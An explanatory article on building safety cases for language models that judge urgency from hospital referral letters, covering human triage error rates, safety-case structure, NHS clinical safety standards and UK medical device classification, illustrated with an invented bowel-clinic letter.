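# Safety cases for language models that judge urgency from clinical letters

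## Referral letters, urgency and the human standard

In most health systems, a patient reaches a hospital specialist after a general practitioner (GP) or another clinician writes a referral letter to the hospital. Someone there reads the letter and decides how soon a specialist should see the patient, which clinicians call triage. Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now read the same letters and propose how urgent each case is. A hospital that wants to act on those proposals needs a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. To make that argument, the hospital will eventually have to compare the model with the people who do triage today, so it needs to know what their work involves and how well they do it.

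A referral letter is mostly free text. A full one gives the symptoms and how long they have lasted, examination findings, test results, other illnesses, current treatment and the GP's suspected diagnosis. Many letters omit some of this. Of the 447 letters in *Referral letters to pediatric rheumatology*, 94% described symptoms, but 55% named a suspected diagnosis and 48% recorded an examination of the joints and muscles. The 63 letters that staff triaged late had an average of 2.9 of the components the researchers looked for, compared with 4.4 for the rest. Family doctors wrote three-quarters of the letters triaged late and four in ten of the others, so some of the gap may come from who wrote the letters.

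The person who reads the referral letter also varies. In most rheumatology services it is a consultant or a senior registrar, according to Roberts (2026) in *Automating the triage of rheumatology outpatient referrals*. At a Canadian clinic described in *Optimizing the interprofessional workforce for centralized intake of patients*, about 6,000 referrals a year arrived by fax. A clerk typed the details of each into a database, and a nurse then read every referral, urgent ones first. The nurse also looked up recent blood tests, scans and medication in a provincial database and asked the referring doctor for anything missing. A model that receives only the letter cannot do either, which is easy to overlook when comparing people with software.

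### An invented letter

The letter below is invented, as are the patient and the GP.

> Dear colleague,
>
> I would be grateful for a routine appointment in the bowel clinic for this 58-year-old man. He has had looser stools than usual for about three months. No rectal bleeding. Weight steady. His sister had bowel cancer. Abdomen soft, no mass felt. Probably irritable bowel, but I cannot exclude something sinister.
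>
> With thanks
>
> *Results:* haemoglobin 138 g/L; FIT 46 micrograms Hb/g

The last item is a faecal immunochemical test (FIT), which detects small amounts of blood in a stool sample. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) sets the English threshold in its guideline *Suspected cancer* (2015, last updated April 2026). Adults with a result of at least 10 micrograms of haemoglobin per gram of faeces should go onto the suspected cancer pathway. This man's result is 46, so his letter belongs on that pathway, but his GP has asked for a routine appointment, perhaps because the letter was already half written when the result came back.

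Most of the letter's wording is misleading. Under NICE's criteria, a change in bowel habit is enough for a GP to offer the test, even without bleeding, so "No rectal bleeding" is less reassuring than it sounds. The sister's cancer is not among those criteria. The phrase about something sinister could mean real worry or ordinary caution.

The cut-off of 10 is a compromise. In NICE's *Quantitative faecal immunochemical testing to guide colorectal cancer pathway referral* (2023), the economic model favoured higher thresholds, which would mean fewer colonoscopies. But the committee thought there was too little evidence on following up patients below a higher threshold, and worried that doctors would trust the test less if it missed more cancers. Even when the result is low, NICE wants no delay in referral if there is strong clinical concern about continuing symptoms.

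### What a category means in waiting time

An urgency category limits how long a patient should wait. Roberts used five: emergency (within 1 day), hyper-urgent (7 days), urgent (1 month), semi-urgent (3 months) and routine (12 months). The rule was to pick the longest wait that did not risk death or permanent damage. NICE uses a different set of terms for suspected cancer. "Immediate" means within a few hours, "very urgent" within 48 hours and "urgent" within two weeks, while a patient on the suspected cancer pathway should have a diagnosis or an all-clear within 28 days. NICE gives no number of days for "non-urgent". Because "urgent" allows two weeks in one scheme and a month in the other, a model's test result means little to readers unless they know which scheme applied.

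Actual waits are often longer than the limits. NHS England's *Cancer Waiting Times, June 2026* (2026) reports that 79.0% of people were told whether they had cancer within 28 days of an urgent referral, against a standard of 80%. Of those who started treatment for cancer, 69.9% did so within 62 days, against a standard of 85%. For other hospital care, the standard is that 92% of patients start treatment within 18 weeks, but Kirby's *NHS likely to fall ‘a long way short’ of waiting times target* (2026) reports that only around 65% of waits are under 18 weeks. The government has pledged to restore that standard by July 2029, and the Health Foundation's *Two years down, three to go* (2026) examines whether it will. Kirby reports the think tank's projection that, if recent trends continue, the health service will need 35 weeks to treat 92% of patients.

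One clock stops at an answer and the other at treatment, so the figures are not exactly comparable, but the difference for the man in the invented letter is still large. On the cancer pathway, he would probably have an answer within four weeks. On the routine list, he would join a queue in which about a third of waits have already passed 18 weeks.

Under-triage means putting a letter in too low an urgency category, and over-triage means putting it in too high a one. *A Prioritisation Tool for Rheumatoid Arthritis Referrals Improves Access* (Cummins, Vangaveti and Roberts, 2015) reports how long patients waited after a hospital in Townsville, Australia, triaged their referrals. The hospital scored referrals for possible inflammatory arthritis on the number of joints involved, antibody tests, markers of inflammation and the duration of symptoms. Patients who scored 6 or more got an early appointment,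 with a median wait of 7.9 weeks, compared with 45.4 weeks for everyone else. One patient who scored 5, just below the threshold for an early appointment, turned out to have rheumatoid arthritis.

Of the patients with early appointments, 89% attended, compared with 68% of the others. Cummins and colleagues presume that the long wait was part of the reason. Patients who do not attend never receive the diagnosis that would reveal a triage error, so some under-triage goes undetected. Under hospital policy, another 37 patients received no appointment because their letters lacked information and their GPs did not reply to a request for it.

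The harm from delay depends on the disease. Roberts cites evidence linking late assessment of early inflammatory arthritis with worse joints and worse function years later. For cancer, Cancer Research UK's *Variation in performance on the Faster Diagnosis Pathway* (2025) reports that delay can affect treatment options and outcomes, and that around 6% of urgent suspected cancer referrals end in a cancer diagnosis. An urgent category means that a risk is worth checking quickly, so it can be correct even for a patient who turns out to be well.

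Over-triage is safer for the individual patient, but it uses up early appointments. The ordinary triage process in Townsville put 87% of referrals in the most urgent of three categories. In 2011, with one rheumatologist and 1,113 new patients waiting, people with inflammatory arthritis whom the hospital had classed as urgent waited more than a year. The scoring tool gave early appointments to half the referrals it scored and still picked up 25 of the 26 people with rheumatoid arthritis who attended.

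### From letter to queue

A system that triages with a language model does roughly the following.

1. It takes in the letter. If the letter is a scan or a fax, software first converts the image into text.
2. It places that text inside a prompt, the written instructions for the model. The simpler of the two prompts in Roberts described the task as that of an expert rheumatologist, listed the five categories with their time limits, and asked for the one that let the patient wait as long as was safe.
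3. The model generates an answer, usually a category with a sentence or two of reasoning.
4. Other software picks the category out of the answer and writes it into a field in the hospital's records.
5. The field determines the queue. A clerk may book from it directly, or a clinician may check it first.

"The system" here means the model together with its prompt, document handling, filters, thresholds and user interface. It makes no difference to the patient which part fails. If the results in the invented letter had been on a second page that the scanner missed, even a perfect model would have received only a letter about probable irritable bowel.

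*Systematic literature review and narrative synthesis* (Lim Fung, Abdalla and colleagues, 2026) covers ten studies of earlier software for sorting outpatient referrals. In most of them, the developers trained a classifier on letters that clinicians had already labelled. A general language model can start from instructions alone, so it is quick to set up in a new clinic. But it has no information about the clinic's own habits, such as what the clinic counts as urgent, unless someone writes them into the prompt.

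### Counting the errors

Scoring any triager, human or machine, requires a reference standard, which is an answer treated as correct. In rheumatology, researchers have often used the urgency that the specialist assigns after seeing the patient. *Comprehensive arthritis referral study* (Thompson, Haig and colleagues, 2014) used this standard for 696 referrals made on a one-page form. The specialist who graded the patient at the consultation did not know the triage grade. The counts below are derived from the paper's published totals and percentages.

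| | Urgent at consultation | Not urgent at consultation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Triaged as urgent** | 169 | 100 (over-triage) | 269 |
| **Triaged as not urgent** | 41 (under-triage) | 386 | 427 |
| **Total** | 210 | 486 | 696 |

Sensitivity, the share of truly urgent patients whom triage identified as urgent, was 80.5% (169 of 210). Specificity, the share of non-urgent patients whom triage left as non-urgent, was 79.4% (386 of 486). One can usually raise either at the expense of the other. For example, calling every letter urgent would give a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of zero.

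The under-triage rate depends on the denominator. The 41 under-triaged patients are 19.5% of the urgent patients, 9.6% of the patients marked non-urgent and 5.9% of all referrals. A supplier could truthfully quote the smallest figure, but the first is the most useful for a safety case because it gives the chance that an urgent patient ends up in the wrong queue. A two-by-two table also doesn't show how large each error is. With five categories, downgrading an emergency to hyper-urgent and downgrading it to routine are both under-triage, but they could have very different consequences for the patient.

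### How well people do it

Confusion over the denominator already appears in the literature on human triage. Graydon and Thompson (2008), in *Triage of referrals to an outpatient rheumatology clinic*, compared the grade a rheumatologist gave each of 206 referrals with the grade after the consultation. The grade changed in 96 cases (47%), rising to urgent in 35. Those 35 are about one in six (17%) of all the referrals, but Roberts reports this as under-triage of roughly one in six truly urgent patients. Cummins and colleagues give the study's sensitivity as 59%, which implies about 85 truly urgent patients, of whom triage missed about 41%.

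The correction changes what "as good as a human" would mean. A model that missed 30% of urgent patients would look much worse than the 2008 rheumatologist under the one-in-six reading, but clearly better under the correct one. It would look worse than the 2014 triage, which missed 19.5%.

The later study probably went better partly because of its referral form. In 2008 more than 30% of the letters for truly urgent patients lacked a presumptive diagnosis, the duration of symptoms or a record of the joints involved, and Graydon and Thompson blamed such missing information for the errors. The 2014 form asked both the doctor and the patient for specific items. The two studies covered different patients in different years, so the comparison is loose. Thompson and colleagues list the referring doctor's own rating of urgency among the items that helped to identify urgent cases. The GP's "routine"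 in the invented letter is therefore evidence too, and a triager who ignored such requests would on average judge urgency less accurately, but in this case the test result outweighs it.

An urgency grade may change after a consultation because the letter left something out or because the reader misjudged what it contained. Giving the same letter to several readers isolates the second kind of error. In a test of 23 language models, Roberts first had four rheumatologists independently triage the same 20 constructed referrals. All four chose the same category in half of the cases. Pairs agreed 68.3% of the time and were within one category 98.3% of the time.

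Raw agreement overstates how consistently the readers judge, because some of it would occur by chance. Researchers therefore use kappa, which is the observed agreement minus the chance agreement, divided by one minus the chance agreement. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. With chance agreement of about 22% for these ratings, the observed agreement of 68.3% gives a kappa of 0.60, which by convention counts as moderate. The four rheumatologists scored 0.79 on weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses.

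Roberts compares these results with two older studies of community rehabilitation referrals. In the first, an occupational therapist re-rated 214 referrals without seeing the priority a colleague in the referral office had assigned. The two ratings differed for 30% of the patients, and the weighted kappa was 0.60. The rheumatologists agreed somewhat better, with a comparable kappa of 0.79, but they were rating tidy letters that a single rheumatologist had written for the purpose. The second rehabilitation study took place after four one-hour workshops meant to make the ratings more consistent. Across 201 new referrals, the weighted kappa was 0.50, and clinicians still disagreed on about 30%.

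Roughly three in ten rehabilitation patients therefore had a wait that depended on who opened the letter, and a short training course did not help. In the first of the two studies, the raters agreed least about the most urgent category, so an average agreement figure probably overstates how reliably people recognise the letters where a mistake would do the most harm.

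## What a safety case is and what it must argue

Every safety case contains claims, evidence and arguments. A claim is a statement that could turn out to be false, such as "every referral letter that enters the system reaches a queue". Evidence is something measured or recorded, such as a log in which 5,000 test letters all reached a queue. An argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. In this example, it must include a reason to expect the same result from future letters, including faxes and letters with missing pages.

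People who write safety cases often leave out the argument. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a published AI safety case that cited evidence for its claim that a model posed no risk of new cyberattacks, but did not explain why that evidence was enough.

### Documents that look like safety cases

A risk assessment lists what could go wrong, how likely and how serious each event is, and what the hospital will do about it. A safety case depends on that assessment but must also include an argument for why the remaining risk is acceptable.

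An accuracy report gives the share of letters a model judged correctly, but patients may not benefit from that accuracy. *Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response* (Sujan, Thimbleby and colleagues, 2022) describes software that monitors emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest, which call handlers miss about a quarter of the time. On past calls, the software recognised cardiac arrest faster and more accurately than the handlers. It outperformed them again in a later Danish trial, but the handlers who received its alerts did not significantly improve. Sujan and colleagues suggest that false alarms may have reduced the handlers' trust in the software, or that these handlers were already too good to improve much.

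A regulatory certificate records that a product met certain requirements. Sujan and colleagues contrast such compliance with a risk-based argument, in which developers must show that they have understood and dealt with all the relevant risks. A certificate is also the same for every hospital that buys the product, so it cannot establish that the booking clerk in a particular clinic will notice the word "urgent" on the screen.

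### From nuclear power to hospital software

Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and the petrochemical industry, the armed forces and the railways later adopted them. Regulators in these fields set a goal and left operators to explain how they would meet it. This approach suits a technology that doesn't yet have settled, detailed rules, which is partly why AI companies have become interested. Feakins and colleagues report that Anthropic and Google DeepMind include safety cases in their safety frameworks.

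In the older industries, engineers start the safety case at the beginning of development and maintain it until they retire the system. Engineers make an aircraft engine safe mainly through design decisions, and tests such as firing birds into it are only one step. Long before anyone measures a letter system's accuracy, someone has to make similar decisions, such as whether the model receives attachments and what happens to a letter it cannot read.

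### Drawing the argument

A long written argument is hard to check, so engineers usually draw it. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) is the most widely adopted way to do this, according to *A PRISMA-Driven Bibliometric Analysis of the Scientific Literature on Assurance Case Patterns* (2024). A GSN diagram is a tree with the main claim at the top. Rectangles hold claims, which GSN calls goals. Parallelograms hold strategies, which are the ways the author breaks a claim into smaller ones, and circles hold evidence, which GSN calls solutions. Other shapes record context, justifications and assumptions. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) defines an assumption as a statement that the author deliberately accepts as true without support. A hollow diamond marks an unfinished part of the argument.

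Here is an invented fragment for the letter system, in words instead of shapes.

- Goal: the system reads every test result that a GP sends with a letter.
  - Context: bowel referrals to this hospital, software version 2.1.
  - Assumption: GPs put all the relevant results in the same file as the letter.
  - Strategy: argue separately about typed letters and scanned ones.
    - Goal: the system reads results in typed letters. Solution: a test on 1,000 typed letters.
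    - Goal: the system reads results in scanned letters. (Undeveloped: hollow diamond.)

A reviewer can see that the work on scans is missing from this fragment, and can also question the assumption. If the GP in the invented letter had sent the stool test result a day later as a separate file, every test in the diagram could pass and the patient would still join the wrong queue.

A safety argument pattern is a reusable template that has the structure of a good argument, with blanks for the details of each system. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) warn in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* that reuse can be dangerous when the argument doesn't fit the new system.

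### England's two clinical safety standards

A hospital in England would have two existing clinical risk management standards to work from. DCB0129 is for manufacturers of health software, and DCB0160 is for organisations that use it. Both call for a process much like that of ISO 14971, the international risk management standard for medical devices, and this process produces three main outputs.

The first is a hazard log, a running list of hazards, their controls and the evidence that the controls work. One entry might read "suspected cancer letter filed as routine because the scanner missed page two", with a page count check as the control. A fault of this kind, an error in how the cardiovascular risk calculator QRISK2 mapped medical codes, meant that clinicians had to review seven years' worth of patients again.

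The process also produces a clinical safety case report, which summarises the argument and evidence. Each organisation must have a clinical safety officer, a registered health or care professional who reviews the risks and signs off the system.

*Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards* (Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues, 2025) explains that a manufacturer can reuse one DCB0129 safety case for every customer, but each hospital needs its own DCB0160 assessment. This division makes sense for letters because the supplier has the test results for its software, while the hospital knows which clinics still receive faxes.

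The original specification covers any product that provides electronic information for health and social care purposes, which clearly includes a letter system. A supplier might still argue that sorting letters is administration and outside the standards, since later guidance refers to technology that affects "real-time or near-real-time direct care" and a letter can sit for days. Oskrochi and colleagues point out that the original specification does not contain this condition.

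The current legal duty is to "have regard to" the standards, according to the supporting information for NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. Many descriptions suggest a stronger duty. Oskrochi and colleagues call the standards legal requirements, and NHS England's *Review of digital clinical safety standards* also describes compliance as required. Since July 2025 the law has provided for a stronger duty, "must comply", and since February 2026 that duty can extend to IT suppliers. NHS England expects future revisions of the standards to use these powers.

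The current versions of the standards date from 2018, before hospitals had language models to assess. NHS England held a public consultation on revising them from 29 June to 11 September 2026. It asked whether to extend the guidance to AI, whether low-risk products should face fewer requirements and whether the standards should apply to medical devices. In 11 earlier focus groups, participants wanted to keep mandatory standards and found no suitable replacement, but every group identified gaps, including AI. NHS England plans to publish a response with its proposed approach. Until it revises the standards, hospitals must use the 2018 text.

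Gigiu (2025), in *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety*, explains that that text fits AI badly because it was written for software that always gives the same output for the same input. A language model may put the same letter in different categories on different days, and the standards do not define how to document that or how to show that performance has not drifted. Gigiu proposes using explanations of a model's outputs as evidence. The worked example is a simulated sepsis alarm, so whether such explanations would make triage safer is still an open question.

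Many hospitals do not follow the existing standards. Oskrochi and colleagues sent freedom of information requests to 239 NHS organisations in early 2025, and 204 replied. Among software deployments with assurance data, 17.3% had safety case reports under both standards and 70.1% had no documented assurance. Some of that software may be safe, and some of the missing documents may exist but nobody looked for them. But no central body monitors compliance, so a hospital should ask to read a supplier's safety case before relying on the software.

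### AMLAS and its limits

The University of York's method for machine-learning components, Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS), covers some of what the NHS standards omit. Its six stages would apply to triage roughly as follows.

1. Scoping: describe the clinic, the model's role and the hazards to which it could contribute.
2. Requirements: turn each hazard into something testable, such as a maximum share of suspected cancer letters that the model may call routine.
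3. Data: show that the letters used for training and testing are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced.
4. Learning: show that the developers built the model in a way that meets the requirements.
5. Verification: test the finished model on letters it has not seen.
6. Deployment: connect it to the hospital's software, test the whole and monitor it in use.

Each stage produces both part of the argument and evidence for it. The developers go back to an earlier stage when a result is bad.

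Paterson and colleagues say they are mainly concerned with traditional machine learning, where developers train a model on labelled examples, and not with large language models. The third and fourth stages of AMLAS are the hardest to transfer to language models, because a hospital that rents a general model usually cannot inspect the text used to train it. Staff can still define the model's role, set requirements, test the model on the hospital's own letters and monitor the results. The safety case then relies more on testing than AMLAS was designed for.

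Even where AMLAS fits well, the early stages are difficult. When researchers applied it to a system that recommends doses for sepsis patients, they found it hardest to define the scope and the safety requirements. Clinicians, developers and safety engineers had to agree on what counted as unsafe treatment before they could test for it. With a system for diagnosing prostate cancer, some hazards were discovered only after deployment. In one, the software correctly detected cancer but marked too little of the affected tissue, an error that a count of correct diagnoses would not reveal.

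Developers also tend to treat accuracy as if it were safety. Laher, Brackstone and colleagues (2022), in *Review of the Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems*, discussed AMLAS with two manufacturers, one of software that reads mammograms and the other of software that predicts unplanned hospital care. Both judged safety mostly by performance figures, which they did not explicitly derive from hazards in the wider system. Two companies are a small sample, but the mistake is easy to make. If 2 of every 1,000 letters describe a rare emergency, a model that misses both and gets everything else right is 99.8% accurate. NHS Digital's *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning* warns about rare conditions for this reason, and recommends involving clinicians in the search for hazards from the start.

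### The case for the letter system

The top claim is that this version of the system, used in this hospital, exposes patients to no more harm from delay than current triage does. Seven premises support this claim.

1. *The use is defined and bounded.* The hospital might limit the system to adult bowel referrals and have it propose a category without booking anything. Good results there would reveal little about children or rheumatology.
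2. *The hospital has found the hazards and controlled them.* These include failures outside the model, such as a lost page or a category that lands in a field nobody reads.
3. *The system reads the letter correctly, including what is denied or doubted.* "No rectal bleeding" must not become bleeding, and "I cannot exclude something sinister" must not become a diagnosis of cancer.
4. *Its urgency is right on past letters.* A model could read the man's test result of 46 perfectly and still choose "routine" because the GP asked for it.
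5. *This holds on live letters.* New GPs, forms and scanners may produce letters unlike those in the test.
6. *Staff catch the remaining errors.* The Danish ambulance trial is a reason to test this directly, since a person and a good model together did not outperform the person alone.
7. *All this stays true after changes.* The supplier may replace the model, the hospital may edit the prompt, and NICE may move the threshold for the stool test. A predetermined change control plan, which is an agreed list of permitted changes and their tests, could cover some of these.

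The premises can partly compensate for one another. Suppose the system puts 20% of urgent letters in too low a category. Then 10% of urgent patients end up in the wrong queue if staff catch half of those errors, and 20% do if staff catch none. A hospital with such a system relies on its staff far more than you could tell from its accuracy figure, so it needs correspondingly better evidence for the sixth premise.

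A safety case can be weak even when each of its premises is probably true. Someone who is 95% confident in each of seven premises, and treats them as independent, should be only about 70% confident that all seven are true (0.95⁷ ≈ 0.70). The premises are unlikely to be independent, because one badly scanned batch of letters could undermine several at once. Depending on how they are related, the figure could be anywhere from 65% to 95%. I would not put such a number in a safety case, because the 95% is a guess, but the calculation is a good reason to work on the weakest premise first.

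### "No worse than now" or an absolute limit

The top claim compares the system with current triage. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) includes comparative arguments among the recognised types, alongside arguments from risk and from compliance with standards. The alternative is an absolute limit, such as placing no more than 5% of urgent patients in too low a category.

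Comparing a system with human triage has the advantage of reflecting the choice the hospital faces. In the 2014 arthritis study, human triage missed 19.5% of urgent patients. If a system there had missed 10%, a 5% limit would have ruled it out and left patients with human triage, which missed about twice as many.

But comparing a system with current triage sets a low bar where current triage is poor. A clinic that missed 41% of urgent patients, like the one studied in 2008, could install a system that missed a third and still report an improvement. Each hospital would also have to measure its own current triage, which few have reason to do until they are considering a replacement.

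The measurement would need a lot of letters. The 19.5% figure comes from 210 urgent patients, so its 95% margin of error is about 5 percentage points either way. If a system also missed 19.5% of a different 210 urgent patients, the margin of error on the difference would be nearly 8 points. The hospital could not rule out that the system misses 27% of urgent patients when people miss 19.5%. A claim that the system is "no worse" therefore has to state and justify the largest deterioration the hospital would accept.

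An average can also stay the same while harm moves from one group of patients to another. Human mistakes vary with the reader and the day, but software may make the same mistake on every letter with a certain layout or phrase. The same total number of errors could then mostly affect the patients of one GP practice. The comparison must also count the delays that over-triage causes for other patients.

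A safety case should probably have a comparative claim at the top, with absolute limits underneath for failures that the hospital can define precisely. One limit might be that no letter with a stool test result of 10 or more enters the routine queue until a clinician has read it. A simple rule outside the language model could enforce this for every result the software can read. No such rule exists for a vague letter about tiredness, so for those letters the safety case has to rely mostly on the comparison with people.

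Even then, the hospital and its regulator may disagree about what is acceptable. Sujan and colleagues write that developers and regulators usually negotiate what counts as acceptably safe, and propose that a safety case should have the more modest aim of making the risks explicit. This helps the negotiation, but a hospital still has to decide whether to switch the system on.

### Confirmation bias and paperwork

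Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer and the best-known critic of safety cases, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and explain away evidence that it isn't. A supplier with a contract to win has another reason to do this. Leveson also wrote that some industries with safety cases had "experienced much higher accident rates", and gave offshore oil as an example. Wilkinson, who reviewed the paper, calls this a bold statement. Offshore oil's accident rate is weak evidence against safety cases on its own, because drilling for oil at sea is dangerous under any system of regulation.

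A British Nimrod aircraft was lost over Afghanistan in 2006. The official Nimrod Review of 2009 found that safety cases had contributed to the accident and had created a "culture of paper safety" at the expense of real safety, according to the MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry*. In such a culture, staff spend their time writing elaborate arguments that a system is safe and have little left for making it safe.

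Habli, Alexander and Hawkins accept that confirmation bias is a credible concern, but they reject other criticisms as resting on false premises, such as the idea that developers write safety cases only at the end of development. Their reply about timing is less convincing for AI. *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, which Habli co-wrote, criticises AI safety cases for concentrating on whether a finished model is safe to deploy. A hospital that buys a finished language model can't start its safety case before the model is built, but it can start before it writes the prompt or decides who will check the output.

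Another defence is that writing an argument down exposes it to challenge. *Artificial intelligence in health care* quotes the Health Foundation as saying that the process helps to reveal hidden assumptions and judgements about risk. The fragment above, for example, includes an assumption about separate files that would probably have gone unnoticed in an accuracy report. But this only works if somebody independent reads the case and has the authority to reject it.

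There is little evidence on whether safety cases prevent accidents, though Habli and colleagues note that the same is true of most safety activities. A hospital can at least guard against confirmation bias by writing down in advance what result for each premise would make it stop. For the sixth premise, it could secretly add known errors to the proposals that staff review during a trial, having decided beforehand how many staff must catch.

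## Stated and inferred urgency, and when the software is a medical device

The first premise of the safety case is that the hospital has defined the system's use and set limits on it. The definition needs to specify which kind of urgency the system judges, because stated and inferred urgency can differ in the same letter. Stated urgency is what the author explicitly requests or marks, such as "routine appointment" or a ticked box on a form. Inferred urgency is what a reader concludes from the clinical content, whatever the author requested.

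In the invented letter, the stated and inferred urgency conflict. The GP asks for a routine appointment, but the stool test result of 46 qualifies the man for the suspected cancer pathway. If the software's task is to extract the GP's request, "routine" is the correct output, even though the man could then wait for months. "Suspected cancer" is the right clinical judgement, but it would count as an error in a test of how well the software copies requests. An accuracy figure therefore means little unless the supplier explains which of the two tasks was measured.

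The conflict is easy to miss because GPs are often right. Suppose the GP's request matches the clinical content in 95 of every 100 letters. Software that only copied requests would then score 95% against a clinical reference standard, and the invented letter would be among the 5% it got wrong.

Copying also involves more judgement than it seems to. A GP may tick "urgent" on the form and write "routine" in the letter, or ask for the patient to be seen "soon", which is not a category in any of the schemes described so far. Somebody has to decide in advance what the software should do with such letters, and the simplest option is to send them to a person.

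### Five products from one model

A supplier could build at least five products on the same language model, mostly by changing the prompt and the screen.

1. The *copying* version enters the GP's stated urgency in a field. For the invented letter, it enters "routine".
2. The *highlighting* version marks the phrases that bear on urgency, such as the test result, and leaves the judgement to the reader.
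3. The *suggesting* version proposes a category, here the suspected cancer pathway, to a clinician who also reads the letter.
4. The *reordering* version shows no category but moves the letter up or down the pile that clinicians work through.
5. The *booking* version books an appointment or returns the referral to the GP, and nobody reviews the decision.

Stated and inferred urgency differ in how much harm a mistake can do before a person has a chance to notice it. The law may also treat them differently. A medical device has to meet legal requirements for safety and performance, and an independent body has to check that riskier classes of device meet them. Other software doesn't have to meet those requirements, although England's clinical safety standards can still apply to it.

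### Intended purpose

Under the law in Great Britain, a product is a medical device if its intended purpose is the diagnosis, prevention, monitoring, treatment or alleviation of disease. The intended purpose is the use the manufacturer claims for the product in its labelling, instructions and promotional material. The regulator is the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). Its report on a February 2026 workshop, *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop*, lists what an intended purpose covers: the function, the users, the clinical context and how the output should influence decisions. For the suggesting version, a statement of intended purpose might read as follows.

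> The system proposes one of five urgency categories for adults whom GPs refer to this hospital's bowel clinic, based on a typed letter and the results attached to it. A triage nurse or consultant reads the letter and chooses the category before anyone books an appointment.

This statement excludes children, faxes and other clinics, so a reviewer can check whether the test letters match the claim. It also commits the hospital to having someone read every letter. If staff later start booking directly from the proposed category, they are using a different product from the one the safety case covers.

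The MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026) rejects general disclaimers such as "this product is not for diagnosis" when the supplier makes or implies medical claims elsewhere, including in sales presentations. In one of its examples, a tool that summarises consultations is not a medical device, but an identical tool becomes one when its manufacturer claims that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning". By the same reasoning, letter software would be a device if its supplier promised "consultant-level triage" on its website, even if the software only copied the GP's request.

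Softening the output from "urgent" to "possibly urgent" is also unlikely to change whether a product is a medical device. People at the workshop, whose views are not MHRA policy, felt that "You may have this disease" did not suggest a medical device, while "You have this disease" did. But under the MHRA's later guidance, even a probability of disease can make a product a device if clinicians are meant to rely on it.

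### Applying the voice guidance to letters

The MHRA published its guidance on ambient voice technology on 29 July 2026. This technology records a consultation and turns it into a transcript, a summary or a letter. The guidance does not cover the triage of referral letters, so applying it to them is an inference. The comparison is still useful because many voice products also use a language model to process clinical text.

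Several of the MHRA's examples are not medical devices. One product organises information from a consultation into structured data, such as a list of current medicines, for a clinician to confirm. Another suggests clinical codes that match terms the speakers explicitly used, but does not infer a diagnosis from what they only implied. A third drafts a letter from the patient's record. None is meant to derive or recommend new information that would affect a clinical decision, and a clinician reviews each product's output.

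The copying version looks for an explicit request and deduces nothing. This makes it most like the code-matching product, so it is probably not a device. It resembles that product less if a clerk books directly from the field, because then no clinician reviews the output. That arrangement could also do the most harm, since a clinician might have noticed the test result. A product can therefore fall outside device law and still need a careful safety case.

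The version that highlights results may or may not count as a medical device. Listing every test result in a letter is much like producing structured data, but highlighting the stool test because 46 is above the threshold of 10 means interpreting one patient's result. Workshop participants discussed a similar case, a weight-loss app whose maker wanted it to explain users' blood tests. They thought it might approach the legal boundary once it interpreted an individual's medical data. A supplier that wants its software to remain administrative should list all results in the same way, without colouring some of them red.

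The guidance also gives examples of products that are devices, including one that drafts a report from dictation and test results, then suggests diagnoses with little or no explanation, so the clinician has to rely on the software. The version that suggests an urgency category does something similar. The only reason to choose the faster pathway for the man in the invented letter is that he might have cancer, so the choice depends on what may be wrong with him, although a supplier could object that a category only concerns when to see a patient.

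The MHRA treats as a medical device an agent that works out which tests a patient needs and orders them without a clinician's input. The booking version is the clearest parallel, since booking a cancer investigation without review is close to the same act. Returning a referral is also close, because it amounts to deciding that the patient doesn't need a specialist.

None of the examples resembles the reordering version. Sorting letters by date or by the GP's own mark would be administrative, but a model that orders them by their clinical content has inferred urgency, even though it does not display the result. A supplier might still call this administrative, because a clinician reads every letter and never sees a category. The order makes little difference in a clinic that reads all its letters on the day they arrive, but in one with three weeks of unread letters, a low position could cause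 a dangerous delay.

### Class I or class IIa

Great Britain sorts general medical devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III, in rising order of risk. Manufacturers certify most class I software themselves. Software in class IIa or above needs certification from an independent organisation, called an approved body, or a notified body if the manufacturer uses the European route. The boundary between classes I and IIa therefore determines whether anyone outside the company checks the evidence before the product goes on sale.

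Two rules matter for letter software. Rule 10 puts software that allows "direct diagnosis" in class IIa, and Rule 12 puts all other active devices, which include software, in class I. In its guidance, the MHRA counts software as allowing direct diagnosis if it makes the diagnosis itself, provides "decisive information" for one, or comes with claims that it can perform or support a clinician's diagnostic tasks. Decisive information may include the probability that a patient has a disease, if clinicians are meant to rely on it to choose treatment or management.

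On this reading, the suggesting version is probably class IIa when it sorts suspected cancer referrals. A supplier could argue that it is class I because the clinician reads the letter and relies on their own judgement. That argument is hard to combine with a promise to save clinicians' time, because much of the saving would come from reading less carefully. The case for class I is weaker for the reordering and booking versions, because the software's inference takes effect before a clinician has read the letter, or without one reading it at all.

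The booking version, though, would probably not be in a higher class than the suggesting version. Under Rule 10, class IIb is for equipment such as heart monitors, where a change in a vital sign could mean immediate danger, and for certain radiation devices. Removing the clinician makes a letter system much more dangerous, and the safety case has to account for this because the classification rules don't.

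### The draft Regulations of 2026

The government plans to replace these rules. The MHRA published the draft Medical Devices (Amendment) Regulations on 8 May 2026 and invited views on their impact until 19 June (MHRA, 2026). According to Latham & Watkins' *MHRA Publishes Draft Amendment to the UK Medical Devices Regulations* (2026), the plan was to adopt them in December 2026 and bring them into force in June 2027, subject to Parliament. General medical devices would have a three-year transition, according to DAC Beachcroft. The regulations still appeared to be in draft in early December 2026, so the existing rules apply.

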